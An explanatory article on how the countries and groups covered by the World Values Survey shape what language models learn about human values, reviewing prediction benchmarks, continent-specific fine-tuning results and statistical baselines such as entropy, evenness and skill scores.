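# How the cultural make-up of survey respondents limits the values that language models learn and predict

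## How value surveys are turned into data for language models

Value surveys are questionnaires that ask large samples of people what matters in their lives and how they think society should work. Social scientists have run them across countries since the early 1980s, mostly to track how beliefs about family, religion, politics and work change over time. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text to produce text, and almost anything it produces about religion or children's duties to their parents favors some views over others. In the 2020s AI researchers began to compare models' output with the survey answers, which are recorded by person and country, and to use the answers to train models.

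How far survey data can be trusted for training and testing language models depends on its respondent composition, meaning which countries and social groups the respondents come from and in what shares. If respondents come from a narrow range of groups, a model can learn only those groups' values, and its predictions about everyone else are guesses. A homogeneous population, whose members mostly give the same answers, is also easier to predict than a divided one, so testing on it can make a model look better than it is. Both effects produce gaps in scores between countries, so they are easy to confuse.

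### What a value is and how a survey measures one

In psychology, a value is a broad goal that a person thinks is worth pursuing in most situations and uses to judge what to do. People also rank their values by importance, which distinguishes values from norms and from attitudes toward particular things. For example, nearly everyone favors both family and work, but people differ in which they put first when the two conflict.

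The World Values Survey (WVS), the largest non-commercial project of this kind, begins with six questions on how important family, friends, leisure time, politics, work and religion are in the respondent's life. The interviewer codes each answer as 1 (very important), 2 (rather important), 3 (not very important) or 4 (not at all important). Interviewers must read each question word for word, and they code "don't know" only if the respondent brings it up. Later questions cover whether people agree that having children is a duty toward society, and how much they trust the police or people of another religion.

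Many of these items are not about values in the strict sense. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used a scheme from the psychologist Milton Rokeach to separate questions about what people ought to do from questions about how the world is (such as whether elections are fair) or what the respondent's habits are (such as attending religious services). It kept 41 of 59 groups of related questions as prescriptive, on the reasoning that the rest imply nothing about what an AI system should recommend. It also kept together the items that interviewers ask together, because a person's answers on family, work and leisure are more informative jointly than one at a time. The way answers go together, in one person or in a population, is a value pattern, and a model can get single questions right while missing this pattern.

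### Whom the surveys reach

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started the WVS in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study (EVS). It runs in waves of about five years, and recent AI work draws mostly on the seventh, from 2017 to 2022. For that wave, the EVS surveyed Europe, the WVS surveyed nearly everywhere else, and both asked a common core of questions. Their joint file covers 156,658 respondents from 92 countries and territories, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, the German archive that processes the European data. The file includes more countries than the WVS alone but has fewer variables, 231 compared with 613.

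Agarwal and colleagues call this joint file the Integrated Values Survey (IVS). GESIS uses nearly the same name, *Integrated Values Surveys 1981-2022*, for a different, larger file that goes back four decades and covers 118 countries and territories. The smaller file covers 92, so a paper with that figure is based on it.

A country enters the WVS when a researcher, its principal investigator, raises the money for fieldwork there. Coverage therefore depends more on funding than on any plan to represent the world evenly. Where local money is short, foreign funders sometimes pay. The World Values Survey's *Funding Partners* credits one research project at the University of Southampton in Britain with funding the survey in eleven countries, including Iran, Ethiopia, Vietnam and Venezuela, while the World Bank paid for Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Lebanon.

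The joint file has large gaps. Its only sub-Saharan African countries are Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, its only Caribbean territory is Puerto Rico, and it includes none of the Gulf monarchies. The EVS supplied 38 percent of all respondents, though its region has only about a tenth of the world's people. The organizers know about these gaps, and the World Values Survey (2025) singled out Central America, sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and the Middle East in its call for investigators for the eighth wave. But European fieldwork for the next round is planned for 2026 and 2027 under the two organizations' agreement (European Values Study, 2023), so the 2017–2022 file will probably remain the broadest recent picture for some time.

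Within each country, the national team draws a random sample of adults who live in private households, often in several stages, and interviews most of them face to face. The World Values Survey sets a target of 1,200 respondents, or 1,000 where the population is under two million and at least 1,500 in large and diverse countries such as China or the United States. These targets are effective sample sizes, so teams that cluster interviews in a few districts have to do extra ones. Neighbors resemble each other, and clustered interviews therefore provide less information than the same number scattered at random. Because the targets differ little between small and large countries (1,000 respondents in Andorra and at least 1,500 in China), a pooled file comes closer to weighting countries equally than to weighting them by population.

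National samples have holes of their own. Teams must translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15 percent of the population speaks, a rule that can pass over tens of millions of people in a big country. In India the interviewers worked only in Hindi. WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey* explains that a sample has to cover 95 percent of the population and may skip small regions for practical reasons. The Indonesian sample for the eighth wave has 2,306 respondents from 18 of the country's 38 provinces, none of them in Papua, and 59 percent of the respondents are women. Statisticians can correct the surplus of women by giving the men's answers more weight. They can do nothing of the kind for Papua. (Whether a question means the same thing in all these languages is a further problem, even with a perfect sample.)

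### Predicting people, testing models, steering assistants

Researchers can use the answers to train a model to predict how people will answer survey questions. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialized set of examples. Each example might consist of a respondent's country, age and education, a question, and the respondent's answer. Researchers leave part of the data out of training and score the model only on this held-out test data, to find out whether it has learned something general or merely memorized its examples.

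Researchers can compare a model's answers with people's without training the model. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked existing models what percentage of responses each answer to 144 WVS questions should get, then compared those figures with the real percentages in 66 countries. On their scale, 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.86. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt. The researchers did not tell the models which country to speak for in this part of the study, so the scores measure whose opinions a model's output resembles by default.

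The third use, steering, changes what an assistant recommends to its users. It usually relies on preference data, which records which of two or more responses a person preferred, so that the assistant learns to favor similar responses. Surveys don't contain such records, so Agarwal and colleagues used language models to generate them. Given one respondent's demographic profile and answers, a model wrote a realistic request for advice, a response in keeping with those answers, and a plausible response that went against them. A second step expanded both responses to the length and tone of a chatbot's. The team generated about 500,000 of these comparisons from 100 respondents in each of 20 countries. Because the respondents never saw the comparisons, each "preference" is a language model's inference from a handful of fixed-choice answers, which is weaker evidence than a choice a person actually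 made.

A model's success at one of these tasks is poor evidence that it will succeed at the others. For example, a model may accurately predict that most Moroccans put religion first and still give a Moroccan user advice that ignores religion.

### Predicting a person and predicting a population

Prediction itself comes in two forms, and the WVS item on religion shows how far they can diverge. In Morocco in 2021, 89 percent of 1,200 respondents called religion very important in their lives, according to the World Values Survey's *Important in life* (2024). In the United States in 2017 the World Values Survey recorded 33 percent for "very important", 24 for "rather", 23 for "not very" and 20 for "not at all". (These are raw counts, without weighting.)

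When the task is to predict individual answers, the model receives a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old woman in Casablanca with secondary education, and has to predict her answer. Its score is the share of people it gets right. A program that ignores the description and always picks the country's most common answer would be correct for about 89 percent of the Moroccans and 33 percent of the Americans. That score is called the majority baseline, and a model that fails to beat it has not been shown to distinguish between individuals.

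If the task is to predict the population, the model has to produce the four percentages. Researchers often score the result with the Wasserstein distance. Picture the predicted and the actual distribution as two piles of earth on a line of length 1, with the four answers at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The distance is the amount of earth one must move to turn the first pile into the second, multiplied by how far it travels. A model that puts every American on "very important" has to shift 24 percent of its pile by a third of the line, 23 percent by two thirds and 20 percent the whole way, which comes to 0.43. The same crude prediction for Morocco is off by only 0.04. (Liu and colleagues' score is one minus this distance, averaged over questions, so 0.86 means an average error of 0.14.)

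A model can do well at predicting a country's distribution of answers but poorly at predicting each person's answer. If a model knows the exact American percentages and draws each person's answer at random from them, its distribution over many people will be close to perfect. Yet it will give the right answer for only 26 percent of individuals, fewer than a program that always answers "very important". In Morocco, that program does well on both tasks. A claim that a model "predicts Americans well" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the task.

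### WorldValuesBench, an early benchmark

*WORLDVALUESBENCH* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to turn the survey into a large-scale prediction task. It converted the seventh wave of the WVS into examples in which a model must predict a participant's rating from their demographic attributes and the question. With 42 demographic questions, 239 value questions and about 93,000 participants, this gave more than 21 million examples. None came from India, because the paper used a release with 64 countries and territories, and the WVS added India and Uzbekistan only in its final update of April 2024, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*.

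They used a broad definition of a value. They kept questions with ordered answers that make sense in any region, and for their trial they took the first three from each of the survey's twelve sections. The second question in the section on happiness is about the respondent's health, so part of what the trial measured as awareness of values was guessing how healthy people feel.

For the trial, the team grouped participants by continent, urban or rural residence, and four levels of education, then drew five answers per question from every group large enough to supply them. They gave each model a participant's country, type of area and education, asked for a rating, and compared the distribution of the model's ratings with that of the human ratings. The two distributions were within a Wasserstein distance of 0.2 on 75 percent of the 36 questions for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and on 72 percent for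 the open model Mixtral. Two small open models, Vicuna and Alpaca, met that limit on only 25 and 11 percent of the questions, which is worse than guessing evenly across the options. GPT-3.5 Turbo met a stricter limit of 0.1 on only a third of the questions. Its ratings matched those of urban participants more closely than those of rural ones.

The trial's design now matters more than its scores, because all four models are long obsolete but later work inherited much of the design. Equal draws from every group give a highly educated villager in Oceania the same weight as a city dweller in Asia, so the distribution of human answers in the trial doesn't represent any actual population. More importantly, the team divided the full dataset by assigning participants at random, 70 percent to training, 15 percent to validation (for adjusting a model during development) and 15 percent to the final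 test. The test participants are new to the model, but they come from the same countries as those in the training data, in nearly the same shares, and answer the same questions. A high score on that test would not show how well the model predicts the answers of people from places missing from its training data. To find that out, researchers have to leave whole regions out of the training data, as Jiang and colleagues did in 2025 when they trained models on respondents from one continent at a time.

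## What a model learns when its respondents come from one region

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model on survey respondents from each continent and tested each model on people from all six. The experiment fills only a few paragraphs of the paper, which is mainly about predicting one person's values from that person's other answers. Readers need to know how that task works and what the models had already seen to interpret the continental results correctly.

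### From questionnaire to statements

Jiang and colleagues object to describing people by demographic group because it treats everyone in a group as alike. Their dataset, IndieValueCatalog, describes each person by their own answers. They took 253 questions from the World Values Survey and rewrote the answer options as first-person statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death." They then turned the answers of about 93,000 respondents into lists of these statements. GESIS counts 97,220 respondents in the final release of the survey's seventh wave. The late addition of India and Uzbekistan probably explains much of the difference. If so, the study's "Asia" category includes no respondents from India.

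In a test, the model reads up to 200 of one person's statements and then predicts that person's answers to 39 other questions, each in a refined or a polar form. The refined form keeps every step of the original answer scale, so a question on the importance of religion would offer four statements, from "very important" to "not at all important". The polar form merges the steps into opposing positions, so the model only has to decide whether religion matters to the person. Random guessing is right 45 percent of the time on polar questions and 28 percent on refined ones, which corresponds to a little over two options per polar question and between three and four per refined one.

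The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. For each of the 253 questions, they drew people at random from a training pool, showed the model a selection of each person's statements, and trained it to pick the answer that person had given. The largest run used 1,600 examples per question, or about 405,000 in all. Half the examples included 200 statements and half included a random number between 50 and 200, so that the model would also learn to work with shorter lists.

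The fine-tuned model was tested on new people, but its training data included hundreds of other people's answers to each of the same questions. From these answers, it could learn how common each answer is and which answers tend to go together in one person (the value patterns). A model trained on a single region learns the answer frequencies and value patterns of that region.

### How well the models predicted individuals

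The leading models of 2024 did poorly, with accuracies between 55 and 65 percent. The table gives the main results from Jiang and colleagues, in percent.

| Method | Polar | Refined |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 45.37 | 27.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 200 statements, no fine-tuning | 54.34 | 37.97 |
| GPT-4o, demographic description only | 60.31 | 40.69 |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.46 | 35.59 |
| Most common answer worldwide | 64.95 | 48.70 |
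| Vote among the most similar respondents | 73.73 | 59.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 74.74 | 60.60 |

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, scored below the majority baseline even when given 200 statements from each person. On refined questions, it did worse with the statements than with only a demographic description. It may have fallen short of the baseline because it wasn't given how common each answer is, which is the only information the baseline uses.

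The fine-tuned Llama beat the majority baseline by about ten points on polar questions and twelve on refined ones, so it did learn to tell people apart. But a program with no language model scored almost as well, averaging 66.60 percent over both forms of question, compared with 67.67 for the fine-tuned model. The program searches the training pool of some 92,000 people for those who share the most statements with the test person, then takes a majority vote among them.

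Jiang and colleagues credit their language model with getting more out of less data, because it needed only 1,600 people per question, while the search program dropped to 62.38 percent when they restricted it to a pool of 1,600. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because they drew people separately for each question, and over 253 questions the model learned from far more than 1,600 of them. Still, the near tie suggests that most of what the model learned was already in the raw answers. If a type of person is missing from those answers, neither method has data for predicting how that type of person would respond.

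They also trained models on demographic descriptions ("I'm 25-34 years old") instead of statements. When tested with both kinds of description, the model trained on demographics averaged 65.62 percent, the one trained on statements 68.14 percent, and one trained on half of each 70.88 percent. Demographics add some information to the statements but don't replace them.

### Individual prediction with later models

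Models newer than GPT-4o also mostly fail to beat baselines of a similar kind. Their scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because the later tests use different questions and give the models different information.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models a description of about 60 words for each WVS respondent. It contained the person's age, sex, country and religion, along with their trust in others and their place on two broad cultural scales computed from their survey answers. The models then had to predict answers to six questions, for 10,000 pairs of respondent and question across twelve countries. The majority baseline was 52.6 percent. GPT-4o scored 52.8, GPT-5.4-mini 51.0, Claude Opus 4 48.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 43.0, so the newer models did slightly worse than the old one. Choosing the most common answer in the respondent's own country would have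 scored 63.2 percent, more than any model reached. (That last figure is a bit generous, since Ziaei computed it from the test answers themselves.)

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of four models, reports a larger deficit. On individual answers to the international WVS, every model fell 13.9 to 21.8 points below a simple predictor based on demographics. The models came much closer to that predictor on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, but the best of them only tied with it, and an ordinary logistic regression beat all four.

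*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) tested the most recent models in this group of studies. The six models, tested in September 2026, included GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model read a respondent's WVS profile and predicted the person's life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10. The predictions varied much less than people's real answers but largely kept the differences between social and economic groups. Some of the reduced variation was to be expected, because the models were told to answer "as that person would most likely answer", and the most likely answer for most people is a middling one.

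The way researchers write up a person's answers also affects how well a model predicts that person's other answers. In *ValueSim*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn 232 survey answers into a life story before predicting the rest. Accuracy rose by more than 10 percent over a method that looks up the few earlier answers most relevant to each question. *ExpertIVS* (2026) likewise compares its own written profiles with the plain statements of IndieValueCatalog, using 480 respondents from twelve countries. The format may therefore partly explain why GPT-4o made poor use of 200 statements, and its score is not the best that prompting can achieve.

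Fine-tuning also improved accuracy in Ziaei's study, but it made the model's predictions too uniform in some countries. Ziaei trained the open 70-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 on 100,000 answers from all twelve countries to fifteen questions. On the six remaining questions, accuracy rose from 49.7 to 57.9 percent. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the model's predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as people's answers do. The ratio was between 0.70 and 0.87 in Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, but 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria, so the model predicted the same answer to a given question for nearly all Nigerians.

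Even a good guesser's predictions should vary less than people's real answers, because a short description doesn't determine a person's answer. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser with these descriptions would keep about 0.31 of the spread in answers on average, and the model's predictions for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya fell below that. On whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the model predicted "never" for every respondent in every country, but the average Kenyan answer was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Kenyans were in the training data, so including a country's respondents is not enough to make a model learn how they differ from each other.

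### Six models for six continents

Jiang and colleagues trained six models, each on respondents from one continent: Africa, Asia, Europe, North America, Oceania or South America. The models for Europe, North America and Asia ranked first on their own continent's test set. The South American model ranked second on its own, behind the North American model, and the African model ranked second on its own, behind the European model. Jiang and colleagues attribute both results to geographical closeness and cultural influence.

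The model trained on respondents from Oceania did badly on every test set except those of Oceania and North America, and even on Oceania's it was not among the two best models. Most of the other models did well on Oceania's respondents, but the African model did not.

Jiang and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the Oceania data, which "consists entirely of responses from New Zealand". The data's low evenness index shows that answers cluster on fewer options than in other regions. The researchers argue that a model trained on answers from people who mostly agree is exposed to too few value patterns to recognize others.

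The model trained on respondents worldwide matched or beat every single-continent model on every continent. The best version of global training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 18.24 points in South America, 14.38 in North America and 12.51 in Oceania. South America had the lowest score before fine-tuning and therefore the most room to improve. The Value Inequity Index, which measures gaps between demographic groups, also fell from 2.97 to 2.22.

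The sizes of the training sets affect how much we can conclude from the global model's success. If all seven sets were the same size, the global model was trained on data from far fewer Europeans than the European model was, yet predicted Europeans equally well. That would be strong evidence that data from foreign respondents can substitute for data from local ones. If the global set was larger, some of the global model's advantage may come from the additional data.

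### What else was different about Oceania

It is plausible that narrow data limits a model, and the global comparison supports this. The claim that uniform answers caused the Oceania model to fail is weaker, because there is only one model per continent. The number of countries, the number of people and the uniformity of their answers all change together from one continent to another, and Oceania is extreme on all three.

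Regions differ in how many people they can supply. The WVS asks for an effective sample of 1,200 from a country of New Zealand's size. Because Jiang and colleagues draw people separately for each question, a continent with many countries can supply mostly different people for each of the 253 questions, while New Zealand has to reuse the same thousand or so. Doubling the global model's examples per question from 800 to 1,600 gained it only 0.4 points, which is some evidence that the number of examples isn't decisive. But those extra examples came from a worldwide pool, and reusing the same New Zealanders may not have the same effect.

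A model can also fail abroad because the population it was trained on is unusual. Suppose everyone in the training data lives in a secular country. The model learns that few people call religion very important, so its starting prediction for Morocco, where nearly everyone does, will be wrong. This would happen even if the training population disagreed about everything else. The Oceania model's decent score in North America fits this explanation at least as well as it fits the authors' explanation, a lack of variety, because New Zealanders have a good deal in common with Americans. A lack of variety alone should have lowered the model's score in North America too.

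The way people took the survey may also explain the result. According to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zeland*, the team there drew its sample from the electoral roll and mailed out questionnaires between April and September 2019. Most countries sent interviewers to people's homes. The World Values Survey also lists the United States as an exception, with interviews by web and telephone. People often answer sensitive questions differently when no interviewer is in the room, so a model could learn a style of answering along with the values, and that style could carry over to Americans better than to Nigerians. This is speculation, but it would be easy to check with Japan, which also used web and postal questionnaires. If the Oceania model did unusually well on Japanese respondents, survey method would be a better explanation than culture.

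The continents are rough units. By ordinary geography, North America includes Guatemala, Mexico and Puerto Rico, which are all in the seventh wave. If Jiang and colleagues sorted countries that way, their North American model trained partly on Latin Americans, and its success in South America is much less surprising. Training on Spanish-speaking countries would explain how the model predicted their neighbors, without any influence from the United States. The African data come from only eight countries, and four of them (Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia) are Arab countries on the Mediterranean. The European data are incomplete too, since the WVS left France, Italy and Spain to the EVS. The European model's advantage over the African one on African respondents may therefore not hold for other sets of countries.

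### The missing Australians

The statement that Oceania consists only of New Zealand doesn't match the survey, because Australia took part in the seventh wave. The World Values Survey's record of an early release lists Australia, with web and postal questionnaires, and the country is also listed in the World Values Survey Association's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset (Joint EVS/WVS)* (2022). Ziaei used Australian respondents from the same wave. Since Australia was already in the early release, Jiang and colleagues can't have missed it by using an older file, which may be how they missed India.

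Jiang and colleagues may have dropped the Australians while cleaning the data, or assigned them to another continent or to none. Australians may also have been in the Oceania data all along, in which case the statement is wrong. If the Australians were absent, the experiment is still valid, but its results apply only to New Zealand, not to Oceania. If they were present, the model failed despite having two countries to learn from, so reliance on a single country can't explain the failure. The low evenness index would hold either way, since Jiang and colleagues computed it from whatever answers the data contained.

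### Training on many countries and testing on new ones

A cleaner way to study transfer is to leave countries out of training on purpose. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with the same wave of the WVS. The model predicts the answers of populations instead of individuals. It receives a question, its options and the name of a country, and the probabilities it assigns to the option letters are the predicted percentages of people who choose each option. Fine-tuning moves those probabilities toward the real percentages.

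The researchers used the 65 countries and territories with more than 1,000 respondents, which excluded only Northern Ireland. They trained on 46 countries and 150 questions and held back two groups of countries, the eight in Africa and eleven with medium GDP, including Mexico, Peru, Thailand, Greece and New Zealand. Nigeria and Morocco are in both groups. They also held back the questions on politics and on religious and ethical values, so they could test the model on new countries and new questions separately.

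The main score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average. A score of 1 means the predicted and real percentages are identical. Fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on African countries from 0.650 to 0.881. The model had trained on the same questions, but with other countries' answers. Its score on the medium-GDP countries rose from 0.657 to 0.890. All seven models tested improved on average.

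The effect of a new country is clearest on the new questions, where only the countries differ. There the fine-tuned model scored 0.777 in the countries it had trained on, 0.783 in Africa and 0.784 in the medium-GDP group, so leaving a country out of training did not measurably lower its score. All seven models scored lower on new questions in familiar countries than on familiar questions in new countries. The improvement from fine-tuning also carried over to a different survey, from the Pew Research Center, where the Llama model's score for the medium-GDP countries rose from 0.613 to 0.755.

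A control test by Cao and colleagues explains much of why countries outside the training data were no problem here, unlike in the Oceania result. They replaced the country name in each test question with a random one, so a question might name Peru when the prediction was compared with Ethiopian answers. The score on the African countries fell only from 0.881 to 0.826, so about three quarters of the gain from fine-tuning did not depend on the right country name. The model had mostly learned how people in general answer each question, which is a good first guess almost anywhere. Its predictions also differed less from country to country than the real answers do.

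The model could estimate the world average reasonably well from the 46 training countries, but not from New Zealand alone. This would explain both results, whether or not New Zealanders are unusually uniform. It would also explain why the global model of Jiang and colleagues stayed accurate on every continent.

Cao and colleagues' test was not especially severe, though, because almost every country missing from the training data had a culturally similar country in it. The data left out Morocco, Egypt, Libya and Tunisia but included Iraq, Jordan and Lebanon, and it left out Mexico and New Zealand but included Guatemala and Australia. The study shows that a broad sample can compensate for gaps within it, but not what happens when a whole cultural region is missing. Cao and colleagues also didn't train on one region alone, so they can't confirm that narrow training does harm.

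The WVS has enough respondents to determine why the New Zealand model transferred badly. Researchers could train a separate model on 1,000 people from each of 21 countries, including New Zealand, and others on 1,000 people spread over five or twenty countries. If every single-country model transferred as badly as New Zealand's, the number of countries would be the cause. If only the models from countries with uniform answers did, Jiang and colleagues would be right that uniformity is the cause.

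## Why a homogeneous test set is easier to predict

Uniform answers affect testing as well as training. Even before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate on respondents from Oceania than on those from any other continent. The model may have learned more about New Zealanders, perhaps because so much of its training text is in English, or New Zealanders may agree with each other more. Jiang and colleagues favor the second explanation, arguing that a homogeneous test set is easier to predict. We can calculate how large this effect can be and correct for it.

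### The score for knowing nothing about anyone

Suppose 90 percent of a population answer yes to a yes-or-no question. A program that always guesses yes is then right 90 percent of the time, and this accuracy is called the majority baseline. In a population where only 60 percent answer yes, the baseline falls to 60 percent. The program uses no information about individuals in either case, so the 30-point difference comes entirely from how much the people in each population agree.

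Shannon entropy measures how uncertain a person's answer is before we know anything about that person. If p_i is the share of people who choose option i, the entropy is

H' = −Σ p_i ln(p_i).

H' is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and reaches its maximum, ln(S), when all S options are equally common. Dividing H' by that maximum gives the evenness index, J' = H'/ln(S), which runs from 0 to 1, so questions with different numbers of options can be compared. For the 90/10 population, H' is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.325, and dividing by ln 2 (0.693) gives a J' of 0.47. For the 60/40 population, J' is 0.97, close to the value of 1 for an even split.

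Entropy also sets a baseline for models that give probabilities instead of picking one answer. A common way to score them is log-loss, a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. A forecaster who knows the exact percentage of the population that chose each answer, but nothing about individuals, can achieve an average log-loss of H' at best.

Now suppose one model is 91 percent accurate on the 90/10 population and another is 70 percent accurate on the 60/40 population. The 91 looks better, but it is only one point above what the ignorant program achieves. A skill score makes the comparison fairer:

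skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The score is the share of the baseline's errors that the model eliminates, so 0 means the model is no better than the baseline and 1 means it is always right.

| | 90/10 population | 60/40 population |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 90% | 60% |
| Entropy H' | 0.325 | 0.673 |
| Evenness index J' | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Model's accuracy | 91% | 70% |
| Skill | 0.10 | 0.25 |

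A homogeneous population is easy to predict only if the model has learned which answer is common. A model that always predicts "no" is correct for 10 percent of the 90/10 population and 40 percent of the 60/40 one, so mistaking the majority answer lowers accuracy far more where people mostly agree. This may be why the model trained on African respondents did badly on Oceania's test set when most of the other models did well.

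Real survey questions can differ as much as these invented ones. Americans' answers on the importance of religion have a J' of 0.99. For Moroccans, J' is between 0.25 and 0.34, depending on how the few who didn't say "very important" split. With more than two options, however, J' is only a rough guide to the majority baseline. If a population splits evenly between two of four options, J' is 0.50. If half choose one option and the rest spread evenly over the other three, J' is 0.90. The majority baseline is 50 percent in both cases, so readers of a paper that reports only J' can't work out how accurate a model would be if it always predicted the most common answer.

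In the IndieValueCatalog results, the fine-tuned Llama gained more points over the baseline on refined questions than on polar ones, but its skill score is higher on polar questions (0.28 against 0.23), where the baseline leaves fewer errors to correct. GPT-4o with 200 statements has a skill score of −0.04 on polar questions and −0.26 on refined ones.

### Evidence from individual questions

Studies have mostly examined this effect across questions, not countries. Jiang and colleagues report GPT-4o's accuracy by topic with 200 statements about the person and with none. On happiness and well-being, it was right 78.6 percent of the time with the statements and 79.7 percent without them. On religious values, its accuracy was 72.8 percent with the statements and 37.2 percent without. The statements helped the model predict religious values but not happiness, even though it was more accurate on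 happiness. Without information about people, a model can't tell them apart, so always guessing the most common answer to each happiness question must be right around 80 percent of the time or more.

*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* finds something similar in US polling data.

This 2026 paper compared asking a model to answer as one person, many times over, with asking it directly for the percentage of people who would give each answer. The first method produced far too little variety across the survey as a whole. But on questions where Americans nearly all agreed, it gave the same answer every time and still predicted the real distribution better than the direct estimates did, because there was little disagreement to miss.

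The choice of questions can change which model scores best. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions of the same models that were further trained to follow instructions. The task was to predict how a group's answers divide. On the questions where people agreed most, the further training raised scores by up to 40 points out of 100. This gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and above a normalized entropy (the same quantity as J') of about 0.8, the further training lowered scores. Instruction-trained models tend to put most of the probability on one answer, which works well when most people choose the same answer.

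SimBench's scoring accentuates this pattern. A model scores 0 if it does only as well as guessing that all options are equally popular, and that guess is easy to beat when people agree. A model that predicts 100 percent yes for both invented populations is off by 10 percentage points for the 90/10 population and by 40 for the 60/40 one, while an even split is off by 40 and 10. SimBench divides a model's error by the even split's average error over the whole dataset, which is 25 points here. The same overconfident model would therefore score 60 for the 90/10 population and −60 for the 60/40 one.

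One result seems to contradict this. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested six open models on four surveys from the United States and Germany, including both countries' WVS data. From each survey they took the ten questions with the least variation in answers and the ten with the most. Without any description of the respondents, the models matched the real distributions better on the low-variation questions. With five facts about each respondent, they did better on the high-variation ones. Fröhling and colleagues suggest that a description helps a model depart from its default answer, which is useful only when people differ, and that the description is mostly noise when nearly everyone agrees.

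The study compared only overall distributions, so it doesn't show that divided populations are easier to predict person by person. A model could match the distribution of a divided population while assigning answers to the wrong people. The majority baseline is by definition higher in a homogeneous population, but whether a particular model does better there depends on the prompt and the score.

### What happens when researchers pool countries

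If 90 percent of people in one country answer yes to a yes-or-no question and 90 percent in another country of equal size answer no, each country has a J' of 0.47. Pooling their respondents splits the answers 50/50 and raises J' to 1. By this index, the pooled population is as diverse as possible, even though most people within each country give the same answer.

A standard identity in information theory describes what happened:

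pooled entropy = average entropy within countries + information that country carries about the answer.

In the example, the pooled entropy is 0.693. The average entropy within countries, weighted by each country's share of the file, is 0.325. The remaining 0.368 is the information gained by learning which country a respondent lives in. This information is zero if the distribution of answers is the same in every country and positive otherwise, so pooling raises entropy above the within-country average whenever the countries differ.

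This matters for the claim that Oceania is unusually homogeneous, which rests on its low J'. If the Oceania data come only from New Zealand, as Jiang and colleagues report, the index there reflects disagreement within one country, while the index for Africa or Asia also reflects differences between countries. A one-country "continent" can have a low J' simply because it is one country. (Its smaller sample is not the reason, since with a thousand respondents and four options the resulting error in J' is only about 0.001.)

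New Zealanders may still be unusually uniform. Calculating J' separately for every country would show where New Zealand ranks. If Kenya, Japan and Brazil each have a J' similar to New Zealand's, the low index for Oceania is little evidence that New Zealanders are unusual, and it doesn't explain why the model trained on them transferred badly.

Pooling also distorts the majority baseline. In the two-country example, predicting the most common answer in the pooled file is right only 50 percent of the time. A program that uses only each person's country is right 90 percent of the time. Its skill is 0.80 against the pooled baseline but zero against each country's own baseline.

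Jiang and colleagues use the most common answer worldwide as their baseline. The statements given to their fine-tuned model probably reveal a good deal about where a person lives, so some of its ten-point advantage may come from recognizing the person's country and giving the usual answer there. In Ziaei's data, knowing each country's usual answer added more than ten points. The IndieValueCatalog study needs a comparison with that baseline before anyone can say how well its model distinguishes people from the same country.

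### What the evenness index leaves out

The index treats answers as unordered categories. Suppose half of a population strongly disagree with a statement and half strongly agree, on a scale with five steps. Elsewhere, half agree and half strongly agree. J' is 0.43 in both places, though one is bitterly divided and the other nearly unanimous. For ordered scales, Fröhling and colleagues use a measure called dissention:

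Dis = −Σ p_i log₂(1 − |x_i − μ|/d).

Here x_i is the position of an answer on the scale, μ is the average answer, and d is the distance between the two ends. The divided population has a dissention of 1 and the nearly unanimous one 0.19. J' is the more relevant measure for plain accuracy, where near misses count as wrong. If the score penalizes near misses less, as the Wasserstein distance does, the order of the answers matters and J' can be misleading.

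The evenness index J' also doesn't measure how a person's answers to different questions are related. Suppose half of a population believes in God and half favors a ban on abortion. J' is 1 for both questions, whether or not these are the same people. If they are, a model given someone's answer about God can predict their answer about abortion every time. If the two views are unrelated, the first answer doesn't help at all.

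In IndieValueCatalog, models predict a person's answers from their other answers, so value patterns matter at least as much as evenness. A country could be split evenly on every question and still be easy to predict if its people form two groups whose members answer alike. A high J' therefore doesn't guarantee varied patterns. Jiang and colleagues are right, though, that a low J' limits variety, because people who nearly all give the same answers can't form many different patterns.

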